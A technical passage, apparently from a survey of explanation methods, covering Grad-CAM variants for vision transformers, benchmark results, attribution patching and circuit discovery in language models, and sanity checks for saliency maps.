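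Training applied $w_c$ only to the class token. Cheng (2025) points out that this leaves the other tokens in the last layer untrained. Maps made from these tokens can still pick out objects, but their values do not add up to the score. A compromise is to average the gradient over all 197 tokens. *LeGrad* (2024) tried this on a ViT-B model and found it marginally better than averaging over the patch tokens alone.

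**How to combine heads and layers.** In attention-based versions, each head gives 196 weights from the class token to the patches, and the user multiplies them by their gradients. If one head contributes 3 to a patch and another contributes −2, adding them before the ReLU gives 1, but applying the ReLU to each head first gives 3. *Attention Guided CAM* (2024) combines gradients and attention across blocks as well as heads, then discards the class token's entry and reshapes the rest.

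Applying Grad-CAM to models that combine images and text also requires choosing which values to build the map from. The cross-attention layers in these models often let each word attend to the image patches. Their outputs then correspond to words, so they cannot be arranged into an image grid, but the attention weights can be, with a separate map for each word. When Wall and colleagues tried this with the caption "A dog on a white bed", the maps differed between words and between layers.

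### What changes for other designs

Later designs often drop the class token, shrink the grid of patches as the network gets deeper, or replace softmax attention.

| Design | Extra tokens to remove | Activation to read | Grid for a 224-pixel image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Class | Tokens before the last attention layer | 14 × 14 |
| DeiT | Class and distillation | Tokens before the last attention layer | 14 × 14 |
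| CvT | Class | Second-to-last layer of the last stage | 14 × 14 |
| Swin | None | Final normalisation | 7 × 7 |
| PVT-v2, MaxViT, EfficientViT | None | Last feature map | 7 × 7 |

Swin, a hierarchical transformer that computes attention within small windows, averages its final tokens and passes the result to a linear classifier. CAM is therefore exact, as it is for a ResNet, and Grad-CAM gives the same heatmap.

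Even when the score is divided exactly among cells, a cell's share can depend on parts of the image outside that cell. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) applied the classifiers of five ImageNet models to each cell separately. In Swin and MaxViT, at least one background cell predicted the object's class in 89% and 90% of images, compared with 35% to 55% for three convolutional networks. When Karjauv covered the object, the figures for the two transformers fell to 36% and 38%. Attention had apparently carried information about the object into background cells, so a bright background cell doesn't necessarily mean that the network relied on the background. Covering part of an image also makes it unnatural, so the size of the drop is only approximate.

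Attention-based versions are harder to adapt to Swin and EfficientViT. Swin has no class token whose attention covers the whole image, and it computes attention separately within each window. EfficientViT uses linear attention to save computation, so it never forms the softmax matrix that these versions need. The token-based version still runs on EfficientViT because the last feature map is an ordinary grid, but the benchmark described below shows that the resulting heatmaps are poor.

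### An audit of 175 papers

ViT-B/16 allows 144 versions of Grad-CAM, because it has 12 blocks, six activations to choose from in each block, and two ways of weighting them. Some versions produce blank maps. Wall and colleagues compared many of the versions on one photograph of a terrier. Some maps highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Middle layers often gave more plausible maps than the last layer. One photograph cannot show which version is best, but these differences show that "we used Grad-CAM" is not enough to specify which heatmap was made.

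To find out how researchers report their choices, the team searched Google Scholar in April 2026 for papers since 2021 that mention both Grad-CAM and vision transformers. They kept the roughly 550 available through the Computer Vision Foundation, NeurIPS or *IEEE Access*. They then narrowed these to papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to a transformer, added earlier work that some of them relied on, and read and coded the resulting 175 papers.

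| What the paper offered in support of its method | Papers |
|---|---|
| Only work on Grad-CAM for convolutional networks | 101 |
| A justification, or a transformer-specific method that it said it followed | 26 |
| A transformer-specific paper, without saying that it used that method | 18 |
| Only the pytorch-grad-cam code repository | 17 |
| No reference | 13 |

Thirteen of the 26 set out a distinct method, and the other 13 adopted one of those. Five of the 13 methods were described without specifying exactly which activation they read, so at most eight were described in full.

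The audit measures reporting, and a poorly described heatmap can still be correct. Its sample also leaves out most journals, including medical ones. Of the 175 papers, 135 used Grad-CAM only for illustrations. The reporting gaps matter more in the other 40, whose results depend on choices that readers may be unable to check. Of these, 23 used Grad-CAM as a working part of a system, for example to choose which patches to mask, and 17 used it for measurement.

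The same problem affects comparisons between methods. For their Grad-CAM baseline in 2021, Chefer, Gur and Wolf used the class token's attention in the last layer, which they described as the best way they had found to apply Grad-CAM. Beating that baseline is evidence against only that version of Grad-CAM.

### Thirteen methods on eight networks

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, ran 13 explanation methods on eight trained networks, one convolutional and seven with some form of transformer, using the same 1,000 ImageNet images. The methods included plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, two versions of Grad-CAM, attention rollout, AttnLRP, occlusion and LIME. They ran rollout and AttnLRP only on ViT-B/16 because the other networks lack a class token or use kinds of attention that AttnLRP's software has no rules for.

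The benchmark measured faithfulness, localisation, robustness to small changes in the image, complexity (how concentrated the heatmap is) and computing time. It used two localisation tests: the pointing game, which checks whether the heatmap's highest point lies inside a box around the object, and an energy-based version, which measures what share of the heatmap lies inside the object's exact outline. The last column of the table shows VarGrad, which adds noise to the image several times and measures how much the gradient varies.

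| Network | Type | Grad-CAM, pointing | Grad-CAM++, pointing | Grad-CAM, energy | VarGrad, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | Class token, global attention | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | Hierarchical, windows | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | Hierarchical | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | Local and global attention | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
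| MobileViT-v2 | Convolutional hybrid | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | Linear attention | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | Linear attention | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Random map | | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Grad-CAM came first or tied for first in the pointing game on five of the eight networks. The test is easy, though, because the boxes are large and usually central, so a random point falls inside 61% of the time. On the energy measure, Swin-B's perfect score fell to 0.51, and VarGrad matched or beat Grad-CAM on five networks.

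On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM did worse than picking a point at random. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that this is because the model's linear attention spreads information evenly over the grid. In 20 images, the strength of its final features varied about half as much across positions as in Swin-B, which fits the result. But global mixing cannot be the full explanation, because MaxViT also mixes information across the whole image, and Grad-CAM got its best energy score on that model.

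Grad-CAM++ is also unstable on some transformers. In a robustness test where lower is better, it scored 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 17.2 on ViT-B/16. A few images caused most of that increase, since a repeat on 100 images gave a median of 2.0 but a maximum of 523. On MaxViT-S, it produced a constant map for 78 of the 100 images. As with VGG-16, the denominator in its weights can come close to zero. After a ReLU layer, activations are never negative, which keeps the denominator at 2 or more wherever the gradient is positive. Transformer tokens can have negative entries, so this lower bound doesn't hold for them. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the instability to global attention, because Grad-CAM++ stayed stable on Swin-B and PVT-v2, but they did not measure the denominators.

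In the repeat, which used the team's own short implementation instead of the library's, plain Grad-CAM's robustness score on ViT-B/16 also changed from 1.94 to 0.27. This shows that an unreported detail can greatly affect the score.

Grad-CAM took 27 milliseconds per image, Integrated Gradients took 480 milliseconds, and occlusion took 11 seconds. Rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, at 0.09, but its pointing score of 0.64 was only slightly above chance.

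### Why the faithfulness scores hardly differ

The benchmark's main faithfulness measure changes 224 randomly chosen pixels, repeats this 20 times per image, and correlates the change in the model's output with the total attribution of the changed pixels. Average scores for all methods and networks fell between −0.07 and 0.09. A statistical test found no consistent differences between methods (p = 0.57).

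The set-up explains much of this. The changed pixels make up less than half a percent of the image, so the output should barely move. Twenty repeats are also very few. A correlation between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers has a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the scores for single images varied by 0.22 to 0.25. The researchers had reduced the repeats from the software's default of 100 to save time. They also removed the sign of every attribution before scoring, so a pixel that lowered the output counted the same as one that raised it, although changing them should move the output in opposite directions.

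A second measure, which changes pixels in order of attribution, separated the methods somewhat better, but not significantly after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055). Grad-CAM scored 0.23 on ResNet-50 and −0.09 on MaxViT-S. The benchmark therefore supports conclusions about localisation and stability, but not about which method is most faithful.

### Keeping negative evidence with BiCAM

Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, keep the negative values that Grad-CAM's ReLU discards. For each patch $i$, their method, BiCAM, computes

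$$M_i=\sum_{l}\sum_{h}\alpha_{h,i}^{(l)}\,\big(v_{h,i}^{(l)}\cdot g_h^{(l)}\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the class token's attention to the patch in head $h$ of block $l$, $v$ is the patch's value vector, and $g$ is the gradient of the target score with respect to the head's output for the class token. If a patch has an attention weight of 0.4 and the dot product of its value vector and the gradient is −1, it contributes −0.4. BiCAM sums these contributions over the last eight of ViT-B/16's 12 blocks and applies no ReLU. For a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the "tusker" map was positive on the elephant and negative on the zebra, and the "zebra" map was the reverse.

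A negative value means that strengthening the patch's contribution slightly would lower the score for "tusker", but removing the zebra would not necessarily raise it.

Su and Luo compared BiCAM with three other methods on ViT-B/16. Overlap is the area shared by the highlighted region and the object, divided by their combined area. Faithfulness is a deletion gap like the one measured for BERT, but with image patches removed instead of text tokens. Higher is better for both.

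| Method | Overlap: ImageNet | Overlap: VOC | Overlap: COCO | Faithfulness: ImageNet | Faithfulness: VOC | Faithfulness: COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| LRP-based method | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Attention Guided CAM | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| BiCAM | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

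BiCAM outperforms rollout by a wide margin and outperforms Attention Guided CAM by a small one. The LRP-based method in the comparison is the one Chefer, Gur and Wolf published in 2021, so the results do not show how BiCAM compares with AttnLRP or CP-LRP.

BiCAM's overlap on ImageNet also came with lower precision, as only 59% of the area it highlighted belonged to the object, against 83% for Attention Guided CAM. The test rescales each map to between 0 and 1 and counts everything above 0.5 as part of the object. If a signed map runs from −2 to 1, a patch with no effect is rescaled to 0.67 and is counted too. For VOC and COCO, Su and Luo scored positive and negative values separately, which avoids this problem.

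BiCAM's settings were also chosen for localisation on VOC, one of the datasets in the comparison. Using all 12 blocks lowered the overlap from 0.37 to 0.28 but raised faithfulness from 0.463 to 0.475. For DeiT and Swin, the paper shows only example heatmaps.

The ratio of positive to negative values might also help detect images that an attacker has altered. In tests with three attacks, the change in this ratio separated altered from clean images with an average score of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But measuring the change requires the clean version of the same image, which a defender usually doesn't have.

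### Does a method's record on convolutional networks carry over?

Nishankar and colleagues ranked the explanation methods by pointing-game score on each network and found that the rankings agreed only weakly across networks. The average rank correlation between two networks was 0.35, and between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was 0.17.

Method rankings on ResNet-50 carried over to some transformers but not others. On the energy measure, which covered six methods, Grad-CAM ranked first or tied for first on ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, and plain gradients ranked last or tied for last on all three. On EfficientViT-B2, however, Grad-CAM ranked last. Robustness rankings carried over even less reliably. Grad-CAM++ was the most stable method on ResNet-50 but the least stable on ViT-B/16.

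The benchmark cannot fully separate the effects of a network's design from those of its size, because its networks range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters and most designs have only one example. It does show that a method that works on ResNet-50 may not work on a transformer. Grad-CAM is a reasonable first choice for locating objects in transformers with softmax attention, provided the user reports which activation, gradient and layers they used. VarGrad has a better record on transformers with linear attention.

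## How to attribute a language model's output to its internal parts

Gradients and relevance rules can assign credit to a language model's attention heads, its neurons and the connections between them, as well as to its input tokens. Researchers use these attributions to find circuits, which are small sets of internal parts that are enough to perform a particular task.

### Activation swaps between two prompts

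Activation patching measures a part's effect directly, by swapping its activation on one prompt for its activation on another. The two prompts must differ in one important respect. A common test uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should continue with "Mary". In the second prompt, Mary gives the apple, so the answer is "John". The target score $L$ is the pre-softmax score of "Mary" minus that of "John".

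The procedure runs the first prompt $x$ again, but replaces the activation $n$ of one component, such as an attention head, with its activation from the second prompt $x'$. The effect of the swap is

$$c(n)=L\big(x \mid n\leftarrow n(x')\big)-L(x).$$

If the target score falls from 3 to 1, the effect is −2, so the head's original activation favoured "Mary" by 2.

Every swap needs its own forward pass. Testing 1,000 components on 100 pairs of prompts takes 100,000 passes. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all the swaps at once from the gradient:

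$$\hat c(n)=\big(n(x')-n(x)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial n}\bigg|_{x}$$

This is gradient times input, with the change in activation in place of the input's value. For each pair of prompts, two forward passes record the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradient for every component. The 100 pairs now take 200 forward and 100 backward passes, however many components the model has.

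*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the estimate to edges, the connections from one component's output to a later component's input. Swapping an edge changes only what the later component receives. The estimate multiplies the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient at the later component's input. A model with 100 components can have 4,950 edges, but estimating the effects of all of them still takes only three passes per pair of prompts.

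On two of three tasks, this ranking was better than ACDC, an automated search that uses exact swaps, at recovering circuits that researchers had already worked out by hand. But the individual estimates were poor, explaining only 27% of the variation in the exact effects on a small model. The fitted line's slope of 0.53 is weak evidence for Syed and colleagues' inference that the estimates were about twice as large as the exact effects. Noise flattens a fitted line, and two equally spread sets of scores with such a weak correlation would give roughly the same slope. The overestimation is clearer for the few edges with the largest errors, where the score curved between the two activations.

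The estimate also fails completely for some target scores, such as KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their original values. Before any swap, KL divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero and every component gets an attribution of zero.

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two kinds of failure that make the estimate miss important components. They propose using the estimate to shortlist components for exact swaps, and give a way to bound the probability that the shortlist misses an important one.

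### Which errors Integrated Gradients and RelP repair

Saturation affects internal activations as well as inputs. If a unit's activation $h$ feeds the function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-h)$, changing $h$ from 2 to 0 lowers the output by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so a gradient-based estimate of the effect is also zero. Integrated Gradients corrects this estimate.

Normalisation causes a different error. The gradient is also zero for a two-entry vector such as (1, 3), so it predicts no change when (3, 1) is swapped in, but the second output falls by 2. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with a coefficient from the LRP rules. The rule for normalisation holds the standard deviation constant, which gives the correct fall of 2.

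| Swap | Exact effect | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturating function, 2 to 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Normalisation, (1, 3) to (3, 1) | −2 | 0 | −2, but a few steps can miss it | −2 |
| Normalisation, (1, 3) to (1, 5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows an error that RelP's repair introduces. If a swap stretches a vector without changing its normalised value, RelP gives a nonzero estimate even though the true effect is zero.

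**Neuron conductance** extends Integrated Gradients to internal units. It moves the input embeddings from the second prompt to the first in $m$ steps and records the unit's activation $h^{(i)}$ at each step:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_h=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(h^{(i)}-h^{(i-1)}\big)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\bigg|_{x^{(i)}}$$

By the chain rule, a layer's conductances add up to the difference between the two prompts' scores if all information passes through that layer and the numerical integration uses enough steps. Positive values favour the first prompt's answer, so their sign is opposite to that of a swap's effect.

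Circuit studies often approximate conductance by multiplying the activation's total change by the average gradient. Suppose a neuron rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path and then stays there, while the score's gradient with respect to the neuron is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second. The conductance is 1, but the approximation gives ½. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, found that the two values agree closely in practice.

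For an edge, the shortcut multiplies the total change in the earlier component's output by the average gradient at the later component's input. Interpolating the input embeddings takes one set of passes per step. A variant that interpolates each layer's activations separately takes more computation, because five steps on a 32-layer model become 160.

RelP needs no steps. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared it with the plain gradient on 100 pairs of prompts from the "Mary and John" task, measuring how well each method's estimates correlated with the results of exact swaps. They did this for three kinds of activation: the residual stream (the running vector for each token, to which every block adds its output), attention outputs, and the outputs of feed-forward (MLP) blocks.

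| Model | Residual stream: gradient | Residual stream: RelP | Attention: gradient | Attention: RelP | MLP: gradient | MLP: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

Across the eight models in the study, RelP did better in 23 of 24 comparisons. The correlations were much weaker on Qwen2-7B, the largest model, so the good results on small models may not hold for larger ones.

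In a second experiment, RelP found circuits for subject–verb agreement in a small model, Pythia-70M. These circuits were about as faithful as those from Integrated Gradients with 10 steps. Their parts were features from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that rewrite activations in a form people can interpret more easily. About 100 of these features accounted for most of the model's performance, while roughly 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half.

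### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Agreement with single swaps does not guarantee a good circuit, because a circuit leaves out many parts at once. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, test whole circuits on four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are the "Mary and John" sentences, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. The test has four steps:

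1. Rank the components or edges by attribution.
2. Build ten circuits, keeping between 0.1% and 100% of the edges.
3. Swap in the second prompt's activations everywhere outside the circuit, and measure the target score.
4. Compute the faithfulness of each circuit $C$ relative to the full model $M$ and an empty circuit:

$$f(C)=\frac{L(C)-L(\varnothing)}{L(M)-L(\varnothing)}$$

If the full model scores 3, the empty circuit −3 and the circuit 1.5, the faithfulness is 4.5/6 = 0.75. It can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out parts that favoured the wrong answer.

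Plotting faithfulness against circuit size gives a curve. The area under it, called CPR, rewards methods that find parts supporting the right answer. The area between the curve and 1, called CMD, measures how far the circuits depart from the model's actual behaviour, so lower is better. Mueller and colleagues could run every edge method on only three combinations of task and model, with these CMD scores:

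| Edge method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Colours, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact swaps | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Gradient times activation difference | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Integrated Gradients, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Integrated Gradients, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

Exact swaps did surprisingly badly on Qwen-2.5. This may be partly because they take so much compute that Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples. Exact swaps also test each edge alone, so redundant edges rank low, as redundant words do in leave-one-out scores. The gradient methods have the same weakness.

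Another test used a model trained to contain a known circuit. Exact swaps scored 0.28 at separating the circuit's edges from the model's other edges, below the 0.5 expected by chance, while Integrated Gradients on activations scored 0.81.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition on the benchmark and reports that rankings improve when researchers combine several methods or discard components whose effects are unstable.

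### Gradients, relevance rules and learned masks compared

A learned mask gives each part a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its original activation to keep. Training adjusts the weights so that the model still gives the right answer with few parts intact. Matryoshka Attribution (Arora et al.) varies the number of parts kept at each training step, so it learns a single ranking of parts for circuits of every size.

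In September 2026, they compared it with tuned versions of older methods on the benchmark's 12 combinations of task and model. Besides CPR, they measured compactness: how often a circuit still ranks the right answer above the wrong one, with extra weight on small circuits. These are average scores on the validation set for circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks:

| Method | Backward passes per task | CPR | Compactness |
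|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation difference | 100–1,000 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP, with an attention rule | 100–1,000 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| RelP, without an attention rule | 100–1,000 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| Integrated Gradients, 5 steps | 500–5,000 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | 1,000–10,000 | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Expected Gradients | 100–1,000 | 1.31 | 0.46 |
| AttnLRP | 100–1,000 | 1.32 | 0.43 |
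| Learned mask (Node Pruning) | 3,000 | 1.35 | 0.36 |
| Learned mask (DBM) | 3,000 | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 500 | 2.06 | 0.48 |

The plain gradient did only a little better than a random order, which gets a CPR of about 0.25. Integrated Gradients did much better with 10 steps than with 5, but no better with 30. Expected Gradients, here with one random point between each pair of prompts, did as well as Integrated Gradients with 10 steps and took a tenth of the computation. AttnLRP matched Expected Gradients on CPR, also with one backward pass per pair.

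Matryoshka Attribution's lead depends on the measure. Its CPR of 2.06 means that its circuits favoured the right answer about twice as strongly as the full model did, on average across circuit sizes. Such circuits help to identify the parts that support an answer, but they don't reproduce the model's behaviour. The method also trains on the target score that CPR uses. On compactness, it was only 0.01 ahead of Integrated Gradients.

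The attention rule partly explains the apparent inconsistency between RelP's result and its high correlations on the "Mary and John" task. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list such a rule but did not use it in their experiments. On GPT-2 small, RelP had a CPR of 1.41 on that task without the rule and 0.25 with it, which is no better than random. On Qwen-2.5, however, RelP scored 0.25 both with and without the rule.

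Arora and colleagues also found that Matryoshka Attribution and the weaker gradient methods gave largely similar rankings of attention heads but clearly different rankings of MLP blocks. The rankings from stronger methods, including AttnLRP, Expected Gradients and exact swaps, were closer to those from Matryoshka Attribution. In the RelP study, too, the plain gradient did worst on MLP outputs in the GPT-2 models. Anyone using a fast gradient estimate should therefore use exact swaps to check the highest-ranked MLP blocks and a sample of low-ranked ones.

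### Attribution without a second prompt

A second prompt that changes only one thing can be hard to write. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, March 2026) describes a method that needs no second prompt and takes one forward and one backward pass. The method starts from the vector whose dot product with the model's final state gives the target token's score. It passes this vector back through the blocks, holding the recorded activations fixed, to get an equivalent vector for each earlier layer. A component's attribution is the dot product of its output with the vector at that point.

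Attention can pass the vector back through queries, keys or values. Adjustable weights that sum to one divide the credit among these routes. AttnLRP is similar but uses a fixed split.

Jantsch and colleagues tested the method's ranking of input tokens on Llama-3.1 8B by removing the highest-ranked tokens, or keeping only those, and measuring the probability of the correct answer. The method's combined score was 28.1 on factual sentences, against 19.6 for the best competing method, and 30.2 against 11.9 on film reviews. On questions about a passage, the lead was small, at 74.8 against 72.4. The comparison left out AttnLRP and CP-LRP, the method's closest relatives. The researchers also report state-of-the-art results for internal components, using the "Mary and John" task.

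Without a second prompt, a head gets credit for raising the score of "Mary" even if it raises the score of "John" by the same amount. Attributing the difference between the two scores avoids this, as it does for input tokens, and still needs only one prompt.

### Explaining failures on realistic benchmarks

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) studied real mistakes by small Qwen3 models. It applied AttnLRP to the score of the first wrong token minus the score of a correct alternative. A case was usable only if substituting the alternative led to a correct answer and the wrong token's score exceeded the alternative's by more than 1.

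| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Usable | Was the attribution informative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | In most usable cases |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks for agents | 300 | 17.0% | In most usable cases |
| EvalPlus | Programming | 270 | 19.6% | In most usable cases |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | Many cases remained unexplained |

Only about a fifth of the 926 failures were usable. Even if the attribution had explained every usable GAIA2 case, it would have covered just 17% of that benchmark's failures.

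In one case, the prompt banned commas but the smallest model wrote one. The word "commas" had no negative attribution, meaning it did not count against the comma, but in a larger model it clearly did.

The most common diagnosis was that the model gave too little weight to relevant tokens. This partly restates the failure, since the model would choose the wrong token only if the evidence for the correct one was too weak. A masking test gives stronger support. On average, masking about two of the highest-ranked tokens was enough to stop the model from choosing the wrong token.

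When the input heatmap showed nothing useful, Tan and colleagues traced relevance through the hidden states of each layer. This explained some of these cases, but often failed for arithmetic. For example, after writing that $1.0175^{20}$ is approximately 1.4, one model chose 0 as the next digit instead of 1. The traces treated each token's hidden state as a single unit, but explaining such an error may require tracing individual neurons.

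## How to test whether an explanation reflects the model

Benchmarks often rank the same explanation methods differently because their tests measure different things. None of these tests can compare a heatmap with the correct attributions, because nobody knows them for a network trained on ordinary data. Each test can only rule out certain errors. It makes sense to start with the quickest tests, which can catch calculation errors and heatmaps that don't depend on the model, because either problem makes later results meaningless.

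### Numerical checks

If a method is meant to satisfy completeness, the first test is whether its attributions add up to the change in the model's score between the baseline and the input. This test would have caught a small error in a 2018 paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* derives Integrated Gradients for a linear model $f(x)=w\cdot x$ and gives each attribution as $(x_i-x_i')\,w_i/2$. With weights of 3 and 1, an input of (2, 4) and a zero baseline, this formula gives attributions of 3 and 2, which add up to 5, but the score changes by 10. Removing the mistaken factor of ½ gives the correct attributions, 6 and 4.

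Running the software on a small linear model like this one also reveals reversed signs and attributions for the wrong class. This test works even for methods without completeness, such as plain gradients, as long as the user can work out the right answer by hand.

Passing these checks shows only that the arithmetic is right, since even an arbitrary split of the score can satisfy completeness.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

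Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of whether a heatmap depends on what the network has learned. The first replaces trained weights with random numbers and recomputes the heatmap. The cascading version starts at the output layer and works down until no trained weights remain. Another version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the rest intact. They used the image classifier Inception v3, which they randomised in 17 stages, and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

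The second test trains another network on the same images with their labels shuffled. This network memorises the labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on its training images, but does no better than chance on new ones. If a method gives similar heatmaps for both networks, its heatmaps do not explain how images relate to their labels.

The researchers compared heatmaps using Spearman's rank correlation, with and without the signs of the attributions. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images, and a correlation between summaries of the edges in each heatmap.

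| Method | After randomising weights | After shuffling labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changes | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes and becomes more fragmented |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes, but still highlights most of the digit |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly changes | – |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Signs change, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the digit stays visible |

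Plain gradients and Grad-CAM therefore passed, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. The heatmaps from the methods that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

The result of a randomisation test on Integrated Gradients depends on whether the comparison includes the signs of the attributions. Suppose four pixels have values of 8, 4, 2 and 0, and a linear model has weights of 1, 1, −1 and 1. With a zero baseline, the attributions are 8, 4, −2 and 0. If randomisation changes the weights to 1, −1, 1 and −1, the attributions become 8, −4, 2 and 0. The rank correlation between the two sets is 1 if signs are ignored, but 0.2 if they are included. Ignoring signs hides the change because multiplying by the input keeps bright pixels prominent and black pixels at zero, whatever the weights are.

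In the experiments, the signed correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Sundararajan and Taly replied that Integrated Gradients passes when the test keeps the signs. Someone who publishes a heatmap of absolute values should still test absolute values, because readers will see those.

The architecture can also produce convincing shapes without any training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one random 3-by-3 filter, a ReLU and a sum. A pixel's gradient depends on which of the ReLUs around it are active. The pattern of active ReLUs is the same throughout a plain area but changes at an edge, so a map of the gradient shows the edges in the picture.

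### Why the result depends on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that guided backpropagation may have failed sanity checks because of the images used. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so a correct heatmap for a trained network highlights it, and a heatmap for a random network may do the same. The similarity between the heatmaps would then reveal little about the method.

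They designed tasks in which the two heatmaps should differ. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. Both networks reached 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and both heatmaps differed from the one for a random network. The method also passed a test with pairs of photographs in which only one photograph determined the label.

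These results show that guided backpropagation can depend on the model, but they rest on example heatmaps, and the original failure still counts. A method can respond to the model on one task and be uninformative on another, so the test needs to use images from the task being studied.

The result of the weight test also depends on the network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, ran the test on three object detectors, using 15 images. Guided backpropagation did poorly on Faster R-CNN but well on EfficientDet-D0. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation is identical to the plain gradient there.

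The choice of which layer to randomise can also change the result. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.92 between the original attributions and those produced after randomising the fourth layer alone. For each of the first three layers, the correlation was about 0.1.

### Why the test should not rank methods

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that the weight test and removal tests ranked methods very differently. On three networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than gradient-based methods on the weight test but much better at finding regions whose blurring lowered the class score. Several of the researchers helped develop LRP, but their two explanations for the discrepancy do not depend on which methods one prefers.

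The first concerns the similarity measure. For two patches $A$ and $B$, SSIM includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. For identical patches the factor is 1. For two patches of unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. Low similarity counts as success, so a heatmap of pure noise gets a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may explain part of their good results.

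SSIM can also overstate how similar two heatmaps are. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that random weights in Faster R-CNN produced a checkerboard pattern in the heatmaps. The pattern raised the SSIM score even when it had moved to a different part of the image.

The second explanation is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network unchanged. If the trained lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot respond to it either, whatever their weights, so a correct heatmap is blank there before and after randomisation.

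Strong activations also tend to keep their influence when the weights are random. Suppose a unit receives two groups with the same number of activations, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that when the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's total exceeds it at most about 3% of the time.

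Residual connections preserve even more of the original signal. Randomising one late layer of a ResNet-34 left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, because most of the signal bypassed that layer. The heatmap barely changed, which is the correct result when the model behaves almost as it did before.

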